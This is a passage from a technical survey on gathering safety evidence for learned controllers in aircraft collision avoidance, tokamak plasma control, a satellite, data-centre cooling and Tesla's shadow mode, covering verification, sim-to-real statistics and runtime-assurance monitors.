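The model of the pilot matters just as much. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for closed-loop verifiers that includes VerticalCAS, a related system with climb and descent advisories. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending, and the verifiers must determine whether it stays more than 100 feet away vertically for the next ten seconds. One tool, CORA, proved that it does for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second,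 assuming the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks but the worst permitted acceleration, the proof held only at 19.5, and CORA found a violation at 22.5.

The VerticalCAS networks have 100 units each, and the starting altitudes span four feet. Sasaki and colleagues note that most research still verifies networks in isolation.

A proof about ACAS Xu also assumes that the sensors are accurate. It starts from the network's five input numbers, so it does not cover an intruder that the sensors missed or placed in the wrong direction. Engineers can widen the input ranges to allow for a known measurement error, but somebody has to justify the size of that error.

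### Five numbers or a camera image

The network's five input numbers make it possible to write the properties down. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, and "near" is a range of distances. The image network with 138 million parameters takes 150,528 input numbers, and nobody can define an aircraft or a railway stop signal in terms of them.

Researchers therefore usually prove the weaker claim that small changes to one image leave the answer the same. Ladner and colleagues include results for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classified 84% of the test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not make the answer wrong. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor camera, but some of these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Neither result helps much when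 an aircraft against a cloud looks unlike anything in the test images.

A different approach is to put a model of the camera in front of the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover whole ranges of them. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce. The sim-to-real gap remains, because only comparison with real images can show whether real taxiways look like the generated ones.

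### Aviation rules for learned components

Aviation authorities do not yet have a settled way to approve such a network. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by the American standards body SAE International, examines why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. One reason is the problem of traceability, which also arises in rail.

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a new standard, which will appear as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The standard covers the development process, which would give assessors much of their confidence in a learned component. The draft opened for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the committee's slides from that month gave a target publication date of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The committee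 seems to have missed that date, since Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, still described the standard as in development in November 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations in concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Grosvenor and colleagues cite EASA papers from 2024 and 2026 under the heading of "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers chose the data, trained the network and checked it in a disciplined way. In their reading, the European and American frameworks also place a learned component behind an independent monitor, limit it with hard constraints and keep a human supervising. They work for a company that builds systems this way, so they have an interest in that reading. But a monitor would address the main weakness of the ACAS Xu proofs, because it can watch the encounter as it happens.

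Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, will probably have to wait longer. EUROCAE has planned a separate document on the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Engineers can compare the ACAS Xu networks, and the insulin network that copies an older controller, with their originals, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no original to compare it with.

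## Fusion plasma and satellite control: policies trained in simulation and run on hardware

A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not copy an earlier controller, so the evidence for it has to come from the simulator where it learned and from whatever trials the owners of the real system will allow. Two such policies have run on hardware that is hard to experiment with. One shaped the plasma in a Swiss fusion device, and the other turned a small satellite in orbit. Engineers used zero-shot transfer for both, meaning they ran the trained networks on the real systems without further training there.

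### The plasma controller on TCV

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it retain heat but makes it unstable. If it drifts up or down, it keeps accelerating unless the magnetic coils push it back.

Tokamaks normally use separate controllers for the plasma's current, position and shape, and changing the shape takes a lot of engineering work. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high, as described in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. The network reads about 90 magnetic and current sensors and sets the voltages of all 19 of TCV's coils 10,000 times a second.

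The simulator, FGE, treats the coils and the vessel as electrical circuits. At each step it calculates the plasma shape at which magnetic force balances pressure. It uses a few adjustable parameters instead of modelling how heat and current spread through the plasma. They include the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and how strongly the current concentrates at the centre.

Nobody can measure these numbers before an experiment, so the team used domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated run, the program drew new values from ranges based on earlier TCV experiments and did not pass them to the network. A policy that works for only one resistance does badly over many such runs, so training favours policies that work across the range. The simulation also added sensor noise, delays and a random offset in the power supplies.

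The reward turned each error, such as the distance between the plasma's edge and its target, into a score from 0 to 1, then combined the scores so that the worst counted most. With a geometric mean, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. A policy therefore gains little from controlling the current perfectly if the plasma's shape is wrong. A run that broke an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, ended early with a large penalty. Training ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and usually took one to three days.

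On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network after 87 milliseconds. Over about the next 0.9 seconds, the network kept the average error within 0.62 kiloamperes for the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres for the plasma's edge. The team had aimed to keep these errors within 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other policies produced more unusual shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

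Some errors persisted, for instance in how far the plasma was stretched. The hardware also had a fault that the simulator's simple model of the power supplies left out. When the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, the supply can stick at zero. Because the team knew about this fault, they could change the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy then learned to cross zero with higher voltages. Degrave and colleagues present individual discharges (single runs of the machine), not a failure rate, so their results show that transfer is possible but not how often it fails.

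### Why larger tokamaks are harder

Degrave and colleagues trained their policies to avoid the conditions that lead to a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, but they state that this does not guarantee that disruptions won't occur. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a protection layer, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

Such a fallback has very little time to act. In the most stretched TCV plasma, the instability grew at about 1,400 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement of 1 millimetre reaches 10 centimetres in 3.3 milliseconds, during which the network makes 33 decisions. Unlike a metro train, a tokamak cannot be stopped safely while the plasma is hot, because switching off the coils makes the plasma hit the wall.

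*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges on EXL-50U, a small Chinese research device, ended in disruptions. Loss of vertical control caused about three quarters of them. The device kept operating, but Xing and colleagues warn that the forces from these disruptions could threaten its structure as plasmas become more powerful.

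The damage is worse in larger machines. A plasma three times as large in every direction, at the same pressure, contains 27 times as much heat but faces only nine times the wall area. If the plasma hits the wall, each square metre absorbs three times as much heat on average. Larger plasma currents also put larger forces on the vessel.

If the owner of a reactor-scale machine could accept one disruption in 1,000 discharges, demonstrating that rate by the 3/p rule would take 3,000 discharges without a disruption. That is 12 times as many as in the whole EXL-50U series, and the first failures could damage the machine. JET, the large European tokamak, reduced its disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%, but even 4% is 40 times the hypothetical limit.

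### Digital twins and newer plasma policies

Learned policies have since controlled the magnetic coils of several other tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists DIII-D in the United States and EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China. On DIII-D, Seo, Kim and colleagues used a policy to avoid an instability that tears the magnetic field and can end a discharge (*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, 2024).

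The simulator Xing and colleagues built for EXL-50U is close to a digital twin. It combines equations for the plasma and circuits, and was set up with plasma states reconstructed from the machine's own discharges. The policy took over vertical control in more than ten real discharges and remained stable while in control. In seven discharges that the team calls representative, the error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with the usual controller, and the policy placed less demand on the coil. To correct for remaining differences between model and machine, the team added an integral term, which accumulates the error over time and increases the correction until the error disappears. The result is encouraging, but ten discharges without a loss of control are still consistent with a loss rate as high as 26%.

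A policy trained with a good physical model can still perform poorly if it receives different signals on the real machine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy for controlling how fast different layers of the plasma rotate. The policy trained on signals that analysts compute carefully after a discharge, but in the experiment it received faster estimates from another program. The plasma followed the targets with persistent errors. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) proposes converting the post-discharge signals to resemble the real-time ones before training. Engineers can find this part of the sim-to-real gap relatively easily by comparing the two kinds of signal on old recordings, without running the machine.

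The range of conditions randomised in training also limits where a policy can be relied on. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) treats this range as the policy's domain of robust use and reports less precise control outside it. In effect, the training settings define an operational design domain. Making the ranges very wide does not solve this, because they may then include situations that no policy can handle, which makes training worse.

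Simulation has to come first for machines that do not exist yet. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a policy on a simulated plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. The paper suggests using the simulator to choose which operating points to try first, then testing in stages. A digital twin can only be built once the machine has produced measurements, and even those come from discharges under earlier controllers. Degrave and colleagues doubted that TCV's archive was varied enough to train a policy, and it had little or no data on new plasma shapes.

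Adishchev and colleagues used simulation to find where a policy stops working. They gave it 1,024 targets for starting up a plasma in a simulated EAST. The policy formed the intended type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end of the run in 58%. For the highest third of target currents, only 28% lasted to the end. The team believes that many of these targets are physically or technically impossible without extra heating. Finding this out on the real machine would have taken about 430 failed discharges.

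A simulator becomes more credible if researchers write down its prediction before the experiment. Wang, Pau and colleagues did this for plasma shutdown in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025). This is a stricter test than fitting virtual patients to glucose curves afterwards, as Visentin did.

### The InnoCube satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a wheel spins up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. An earlier attempt to fly a learned controller on the European satellite OPS-SAT never reached closed-loop control, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026).

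Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained their policy in Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator. Once a second, the network receives the pointing error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, and sets the torque of each wheel. The reward is highest when the satellite points within about 1° of the target and hardly rotates. Moving closer to the target earns a smaller reward. The reward function penalizes moving away, rotating faster than 10° per second and changing the commands abruptly. The last penalty was meant to stop the network from exploiting the reward by switching the wheels violently back and forth.

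The team randomised these quantities, among others:

- the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned), by up to 15% per axis
- sensor noise, measured in a vacuum chamber and then increased by a fifth
- the starting rotation, up to 5° per second per axis
- the error in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism, up to 25%

A 15% range for inertia means that the same torque may turn the satellite up to 18% faster or 13% slower than expected.

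InnoCube's unexpected magnetism shows how telemetry can improve a simulator after launch. The Earth's field kept twisting the satellite, and the team searched for the magnetic strength and gyroscope error that best explained its recorded rotation rates. The satellite's magnetic coils were supposed to cancel the effect, but for safety reasons only one of the two sets could run. That set produces about 0.35 of the 0.46 ampere-square-metres needed on the worst axis, which leaves 24% uncancelled, just within the 25% range.

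In orbit, the wheels behaved in ways the simulator had not modelled. A wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. At low speeds it sometimes did not respond to commands, and its speed reading could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator because it wanted to see whether the policy could handle them without having trained on them.

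An earlier version of the satellite controller first succeeded on 30 October 2025. In December, the final version reached the target in all seven runs of a repeated manoeuvre and in all six runs of a more varied set. Success meant staying within 1° of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds. But the seven repeated manoeuvres took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation.

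The satellite's ordinary controller met the same criterion in three of seven and two of six manoeuvres. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controller by hand for a mission that needed an accuracy of only 17°, while the learned policy had trained for exactly the 1° criterion. Both results also rely on the satellite's own gyroscopes. If these drifted, the satellite could have pointed more than 1° off target without the error appearing in the data. Even if the learned policy's 13 successes count as independent, they still allow a failure rate of 21%.

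The fallback is a "Safety Cage", a form of runtime assurance. It monitors wheel speeds and rotation, and if a limit is exceeded, it disables the controller and leaves the satellite idle. This is safe because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling. An unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights provide no evidence of how well it would have worked.

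### How a few real trials can calibrate many simulated ones

Neither team could run many real trials, but both could simulate as many as they liked. Control variates is a standard statistical method for combining real and simulated results. It requires some paired trials, which are real trials that were also simulated under the same conditions.

Suppose 20 real discharges have an average shape error of 1.0 centimetre. The simulator predicts an average of 0.7 for the same 20 discharges and 0.9 for 10,000 others drawn from the same range of conditions, so the 20 were probably easier than average. Adding the difference of 0.2 to the measured 1.0 gives 1.2 centimetres, a better estimate of the average error across the whole range. This works even though the simulator underestimates the error, as long as it does so by a similar amount across the range.

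Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply the general version to robots and cars. Let F be the real score of a trial and G its simulated score, with n paired trials and k that are only simulated:

estimate = average of (F − β·G) over the n pairs + β · (average of G over the k simulated trials)

The factor β sets how much weight the simulator gets (the example used 1). With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

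(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores of the same trial. Without a simulator, the variance would be Var(F)/n. As k grows, the simulator can therefore reduce the variance by up to ρ²:

- At ρ = 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of the original. Each real trial is worth 1/0.19, or about five.
- At ρ = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each real trial is worth about one and a third.

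These are upper limits that assume unlimited simulation. With 20 real trials and 180 simulated ones, a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results makes each real trial as informative as 3.7 real trials without simulation.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a related method on a robot arm that picks up objects. Together, the two papers show how much depends on the correlation:

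| Task | Real trials | Correlation | Benefit of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections: closest distance to another vehicle (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real trials |
| Robot arm, first policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Saves over 25% of real trials |
| Robot arm, second policy | 60 | 0.59 | Saves over 20% |
| Robot arm, second policy, easier positions only | 60 | −0.05 | None |
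| Four-legged robot: error in following a commanded speed (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The savings for the robot arm are smaller than the formula suggests, partly because Badithela and colleagues require confidence intervals that remain valid with few trials. In their tests, the intervals from ordinary control variates could miss the true value more often than they should, and adding simulated trials could make this worse. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to unpaired real and simulated data.

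With few real trials, the correlation between simulated and real results is uncertain. The settling times published for InnoCube give a correlation of 0.50 over the seven repeated manoeuvres, or 0.87 without the first, which began from a different attitude. Over the six varied manoeuvres, it is −0.05. With these correlations, adding simulation would make each real manoeuvre as informative as 1.3, four or one real manoeuvres alone, respectively. The 0.87 is especially unreliable because the simulated times behind it are all either 36 or 38 seconds.

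### Why this fails for rare disasters

For a disaster, F is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a tokamak completes 100 real discharges without a disruption, while 50 of 100,000 simulated discharges disrupt. All the real scores are 0, so their correlation with the simulated scores can't be calculated. The formula for the best β gives zero, so the method ignores the simulator and estimates the disruption rate as exactly zero, with no apparent uncertainty. The 3/p rule gives an upper bound of 3%.

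Setting β to 1 by hand does not solve the problem. If none of the 100 paired simulations disrupted either, the estimate is the simulator's own 0.05%, which has not been checked against any real disruption. Even one real disruption would help little, because the correlation among the pairs would be 1 if the simulator disrupted on that discharge and no other, but about zero if it missed that one and disrupted on one other.

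Engineers can instead measure something more common, such as how far the plasma strays from its target height, which gives every discharge a useful score. The correlation may be high, but they still have to extrapolate from small deviations to a complete loss of control, where the physics may differ and nobody has checked the simulator. Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

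### Statistical guarantees that hold for the simulator

Another approach is to take the simulator as given and test how often the policy fails in it. In statistical model checking, a program draws random scenarios, runs the policy in each and checks for violations of a stated property. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this check into training. When the program finds a violation, it adds that scenario to the training set, improves the policy and checks again with new scenarios. A policy that passes receives a certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of a violation is at most ε.

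This is the same failure-free bound, applied to simulated runs instead of real ones. A bound of one in a million requires three million runs without a failure, which is often feasible in a simulator. The method also works for networks too large or complicated for tools like Reluplex. It is weaker than a proof because a small share of scenarios may still fail.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) gradually enlarge the set of starting states for which a policy passes statistical verification. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the final region was 224 times as large as one certified by conventional control theory. When they tested policies on a real drone and a real cart that balances a pole, those with larger verified regions did better, so region size seems to be a useful sign of quality before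 deployment.

The probability in the certificate still refers to scenarios drawn from the simulator. For InnoCube, all seven simulated versions of the repeated manoeuvre settled within 38 seconds, while the fastest real one took 44. A certificate that the satellite settles within 40 seconds could therefore have been correct in simulation but wrong for all of those manoeuvres in orbit. More simulated runs would have strengthened the certificate without revealing the slow wheels. Whether the simulator is good enough for the decision is a separate question, similar to the one covered by the FDA's credibility guidance for medical models.

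## Data-centre cooling: a learned controller behind limits and a fallback

Cooling plants are hard to simulate because each one has its own equipment and layout. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, therefore trained its cooling controllers on records from running plants and relied on limits and a fallback to prevent harm.

A cooling plant carries heat outdoors with chillers (large refrigerating machines), pumps and cooling towers. Each machine has an ordinary controller that works toward a setpoint, such as a water temperature of 45°F (7°C). Normally, the setpoints come from rules written by engineers. DeepMind's neural networks predict the effects of different setpoints, and a search picks the combination that should use the least energy. A bad choice could overheat the servers and interrupt Google's services, but it is much less likely to hurt anyone than a bad insulin dose.

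### From advice to direct control

The first version only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. As Evans and Gao explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016), some of its networks predicted energy use, while others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to avoid recommendations that would break an operating limit.

The operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system, which was already running in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, it reads thousands of sensors and sends new settings to the plant.

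The advisory system's record only partly supports the move to direct control, because it covers settings that operators had accepted and is no evidence about those they would have refused. Once operators no longer approved each action, other safeguards had to catch the bad ones. Google also limited direct control to a narrower operating range at first, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range later.

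Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which come down to four main ideas:

- **Limits set by operators.** The data centre's operators define the safety constraints, and the AI chooses only among actions that should satisfy them.
- **Discarding uncertain actions.** The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
- **Checks in two places.** The cloud software checks an action before sending it, and the local control system checks it again against its own limits. The second check can also catch an instruction corrupted on the way.
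- **Handover to ordinary control.** Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the system leaves it automatically if it breaks a constraint. The written rules then take over, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes.

The remaining safeguards are continuous monitoring and constant communication between the cloud and the plant.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar algorithm at two cooling plants, carried out with Trane, which supplies building-management systems. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

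Every five minutes, the program generated about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. All of them satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the program could guarantee. Another 24 limits applied to later measurements, such as water temperature, which it could only predict. It used ten networks for this and discarded an action if

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions > limit

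For a limit of 45°F, an average prediction of 44.2°F with a spread of 0.5°F passes, but the same average with a spread of 1°F does not. This margin is fairly thin, because an action that only just passes would still break the limit about 16% of the time if the real errors followed a bell curve with that spread. The team accepted small violations of these limits. The networks learned from the same data, so they can agree and all be wrong. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that such uncertainty estimates get worse when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

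The team also found that a model can predict well and still be useless for control. The old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network could fit the records closely even if its predictions barely depended on those settings. Such a network could not predict the effect of a new setting. The team detected this problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. This comparison became the main test for deploying a new model.

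In the trial, the learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The team left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site.

### Evidence of savings and evidence of safety

| Test | Compared with | Reported saving | Reported about safety |
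|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in one data centre (Evans and Gao) | The same site with the advice turned off | 40% of cooling energy | No figures |
| Direct control in several data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Performance before AI control | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months | Described as safe, no figures |
| Two commercial buildings (Luo and colleagues) | Trane's rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% | At one site, kept the limits about as often as Trane's rules |

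All of these results come from the companies that built the systems. The building trials provide the best evidence of savings, because both controllers faced similar weather. Google's 30% figure is relative to past performance, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the building trials as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

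The evidence of safety is much weaker. The learned controller ran on alternate days for three months, which gives about 90 days in total across the two sites. Even if nothing serious went wrong in that time, by the 3/p rule we couldn't rule out a rate as high as one serious failure every 30 days. The comparison with Trane's rules is also hard to interpret, because the team had set some limits so tight that both controllers broke them.

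### The Simplex architecture

The case for safety therefore has to rest mostly on the limits and the fallback. This approach is called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi designed for plants that could not risk changing their software (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). In one of their examples, a factory never adopted a better process because the last attempt to modify the code had halted production.

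Simplex combines an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback, and a rule for switching between them. New software first runs in shadow mode, then takes over while the fallback remains available. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated the idea on a process used in chip manufacturing.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses two sorting programs to explain why this works. One is fast but too complicated to prove correct, and the other is slow but proved correct. A checker allows the fast program only to rearrange the list, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

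With a physical plant, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct, so the switching rule depends on whether the fallback could still recover after the command. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated main controller should stay within the range that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

As with the cruise control's backup braking code, only the trusted parts need strong proof. This helps because the building controller retrained every day, and nobody could have assessed each version separately. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, state that engineers do not need to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes.

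### How early the switch must act

Suppose the air in a server room must stay below 32°C, and without any cooling the servers heat it by 1°C per minute (these numbers are invented). The monitor has to allow for the worst case, in which the learned controller has just turned everything off. After the air passes the switching point, it keeps warming for several reasons:

- The monitor reads the temperature every 30 seconds and may need two readings to hand over control, which is the longest delay Sha and colleagues proved for a version with three computers. This takes 1 minute and adds 1°C.
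- The fallback's chillers take 3 minutes to start, which adds 3°C.
- Cooling then builds up steadily over 2 minutes until it matches the heat. The air warms at half the full rate on average, which adds 1°C.

The sensor may also read 0.5°C too low. So:

switching point = limit − fastest rise × (detection + start-up + half the build-up time) − sensor error

= 32 − 1 × (1 + 3 + 1) − 0.5 = 26.5°C

If the monitor took readings only every five minutes, as often as the learned controller acts, two readings would take ten minutes and the switching point would fall to 17.5°C. To be useful, a monitor therefore has to take readings much more often than the controller acts.

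A low switching point also uses more energy, because the room has to stay cooler than the servers need. Limits on the learned controller can save some of that energy. If the local system never lets cooling fall below half of what the heat requires, the temperature rises by at most 0.5°C per minute, and the switching point can be as high as 29°C. But this holds only if the chillers that should be running do not fail.

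At 31°C with the chillers off, the room is still within its limit, but nothing can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states within the limit from the smaller "safe set", from which the fallback can keep the system within the limit indefinitely. A monitor can also test each command by predicting the state it would lead to and simulating the fallback from there. This test could allow 28°C if the chillers are already running, but it relies more heavily on the simulation.

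Another rule is needed for when the learned controller regains control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable first. If control returned as soon as the room fell below 26.5°C, the plant might switch back and forth between controllers. In the building trials, a person at Trane had to turn AI control back on.

A safety filter avoids abrupt switching by changing the command as little as possible. Let c be the cooling as a share of the servers' heat, so the air warms by 1 − c degrees per minute at temperature T. The filter could require

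1 − c ≤ 0.1 × (32 − T)

and choose the permitted c closest to the one requested. At 27°C, c must be at least 0.5, so a request for 0.6 passes unchanged. At 30°C, the minimum is 0.8, so the filter raises the same request to 0.8. At 32°C, the cooling must match the heat. This simple filter assumes that cooling responds immediately, so a real one would need an extra margin for delays.

### When the monitor or the fallback fails

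Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees fail if the real system differs significantly from the model. If new servers heat the room twice as fast, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 21.5°C, and a monitor still set to 26.5°C will switch too late.

Sensor errors can also undermine the monitor. At one of the buildings, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than a sensor in the shared pipe, where a limit of 45°F applied. The learned controller found that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. This saved energy without exceeding the limit if the shared sensor was right. But if that sensor read 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F, and a monitor relying on the same sensor would have raised no alarm.

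The safety software also has to run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switching rule run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Identical backups would share design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

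A monitor that acts too readily can lose its users' trust. The F-16 fighter has one that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and in 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A data centre can tolerate false alarms better, since each one wastes only some energy.

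A cooling plant can return to its written rules and an aircraft can circle at a safe height, but some systems, such as a tokamak with a hot plasma, have no safe fallback.

### A better controller can make the monitor less effective

Engineers often describe a monitor by its coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident. Coverage depends on which dangerous situations the controller gets into, so a figure measured with one version of the controller may not apply to later versions.

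Suppose a monitor prevents 95% of accidents in easy situations and 20% in hard ones. If a controller causes 80 easy and 20 hard situations, 4 + 16 = 20 accidents still happen, so the monitor's coverage is 80%. After more training, the controller causes 10 easy and 30 hard situations. The number of dangerous situations has fallen by 60%, but accidents have risen to 24.5 and coverage has fallen to 39%.

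In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved five successive versions of a learned driver and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the crashes with a conventional monitor that used laser measurements and could brake during the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

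| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the later driver was safer by itself but crashed more often with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26% less alone and 18% more with the monitor. An engineer who reused the monitor coverage measured with version 2 would have underestimated version 5's average crash rate by 39%.

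These cars crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen and don't estimate how common it is. The monitor still helped every version.

The result does not contradict Hobbs and colleagues if a monitor prevents every violation, because its coverage is 100% whatever the controller does. A monitor with gaps has to be tested again with each new version of the controller. That would be impractical for a cooling controller that retrains every day, so its monitor has to cover nearly every way the plant could overheat. A monitor that measures only the average room temperature might stop a general warming but miss a hot spot around a few servers.

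### Plans for nuclear plants

Developers are now planning similar arrangements for nuclear reactors. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models to be used in roles that matter for safety. In its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors (very small reactors), the commission anticipates autonomous operation. In the team's design, learned models propose actions, fixed rules can block them, and a validated physics model makes the final decision. Several parts of the reactor version are still research targets. The design makes the physics model part of the safety system, so engineers would have to show that it is accurate during the rare faults when the reactor most needs protection.

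## Tesla: what running a driving system in shadow mode can show

In shadow mode, a company can accumulate miles quickly by running its driving software, without letting it control the car, in cars that people are driving anyway, though it is harder to say what those miles are evidence of. If 500,000 cars each cover 30 miles a day (invented figures), they pass the 275 million miles of Kalra and Paddock's fatality calculation in under three weeks.

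### What Tesla has said about it

Tesla described the idea in a blog post of September 2016, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*. Where a road rose or dipped, the car's radar could mistake an overhead sign or a bridge for an obstacle. At first the cars would only record the positions of such objects and compare the driver's actions with when the computer would have braked. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake mildly.

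A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious use of shadow mode. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla autopilot shadow mode autonomous regulations* (2016), Tesla would check whether the software would have avoided accidents that happened and whether it would have caused others. Musk expected the data to show regulators "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars".

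In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla also wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars test autonomous technology in shadow mode, and that it can draw on billions of miles of driving data. In its letter for 2018, quoted by Electrek, Tesla wrote more cautiously that it "may run features in the background" or may collect data on road situations it is targeting. This weaker statement would be true even if only parts of the software ran in the background, in some cars, some of the time.

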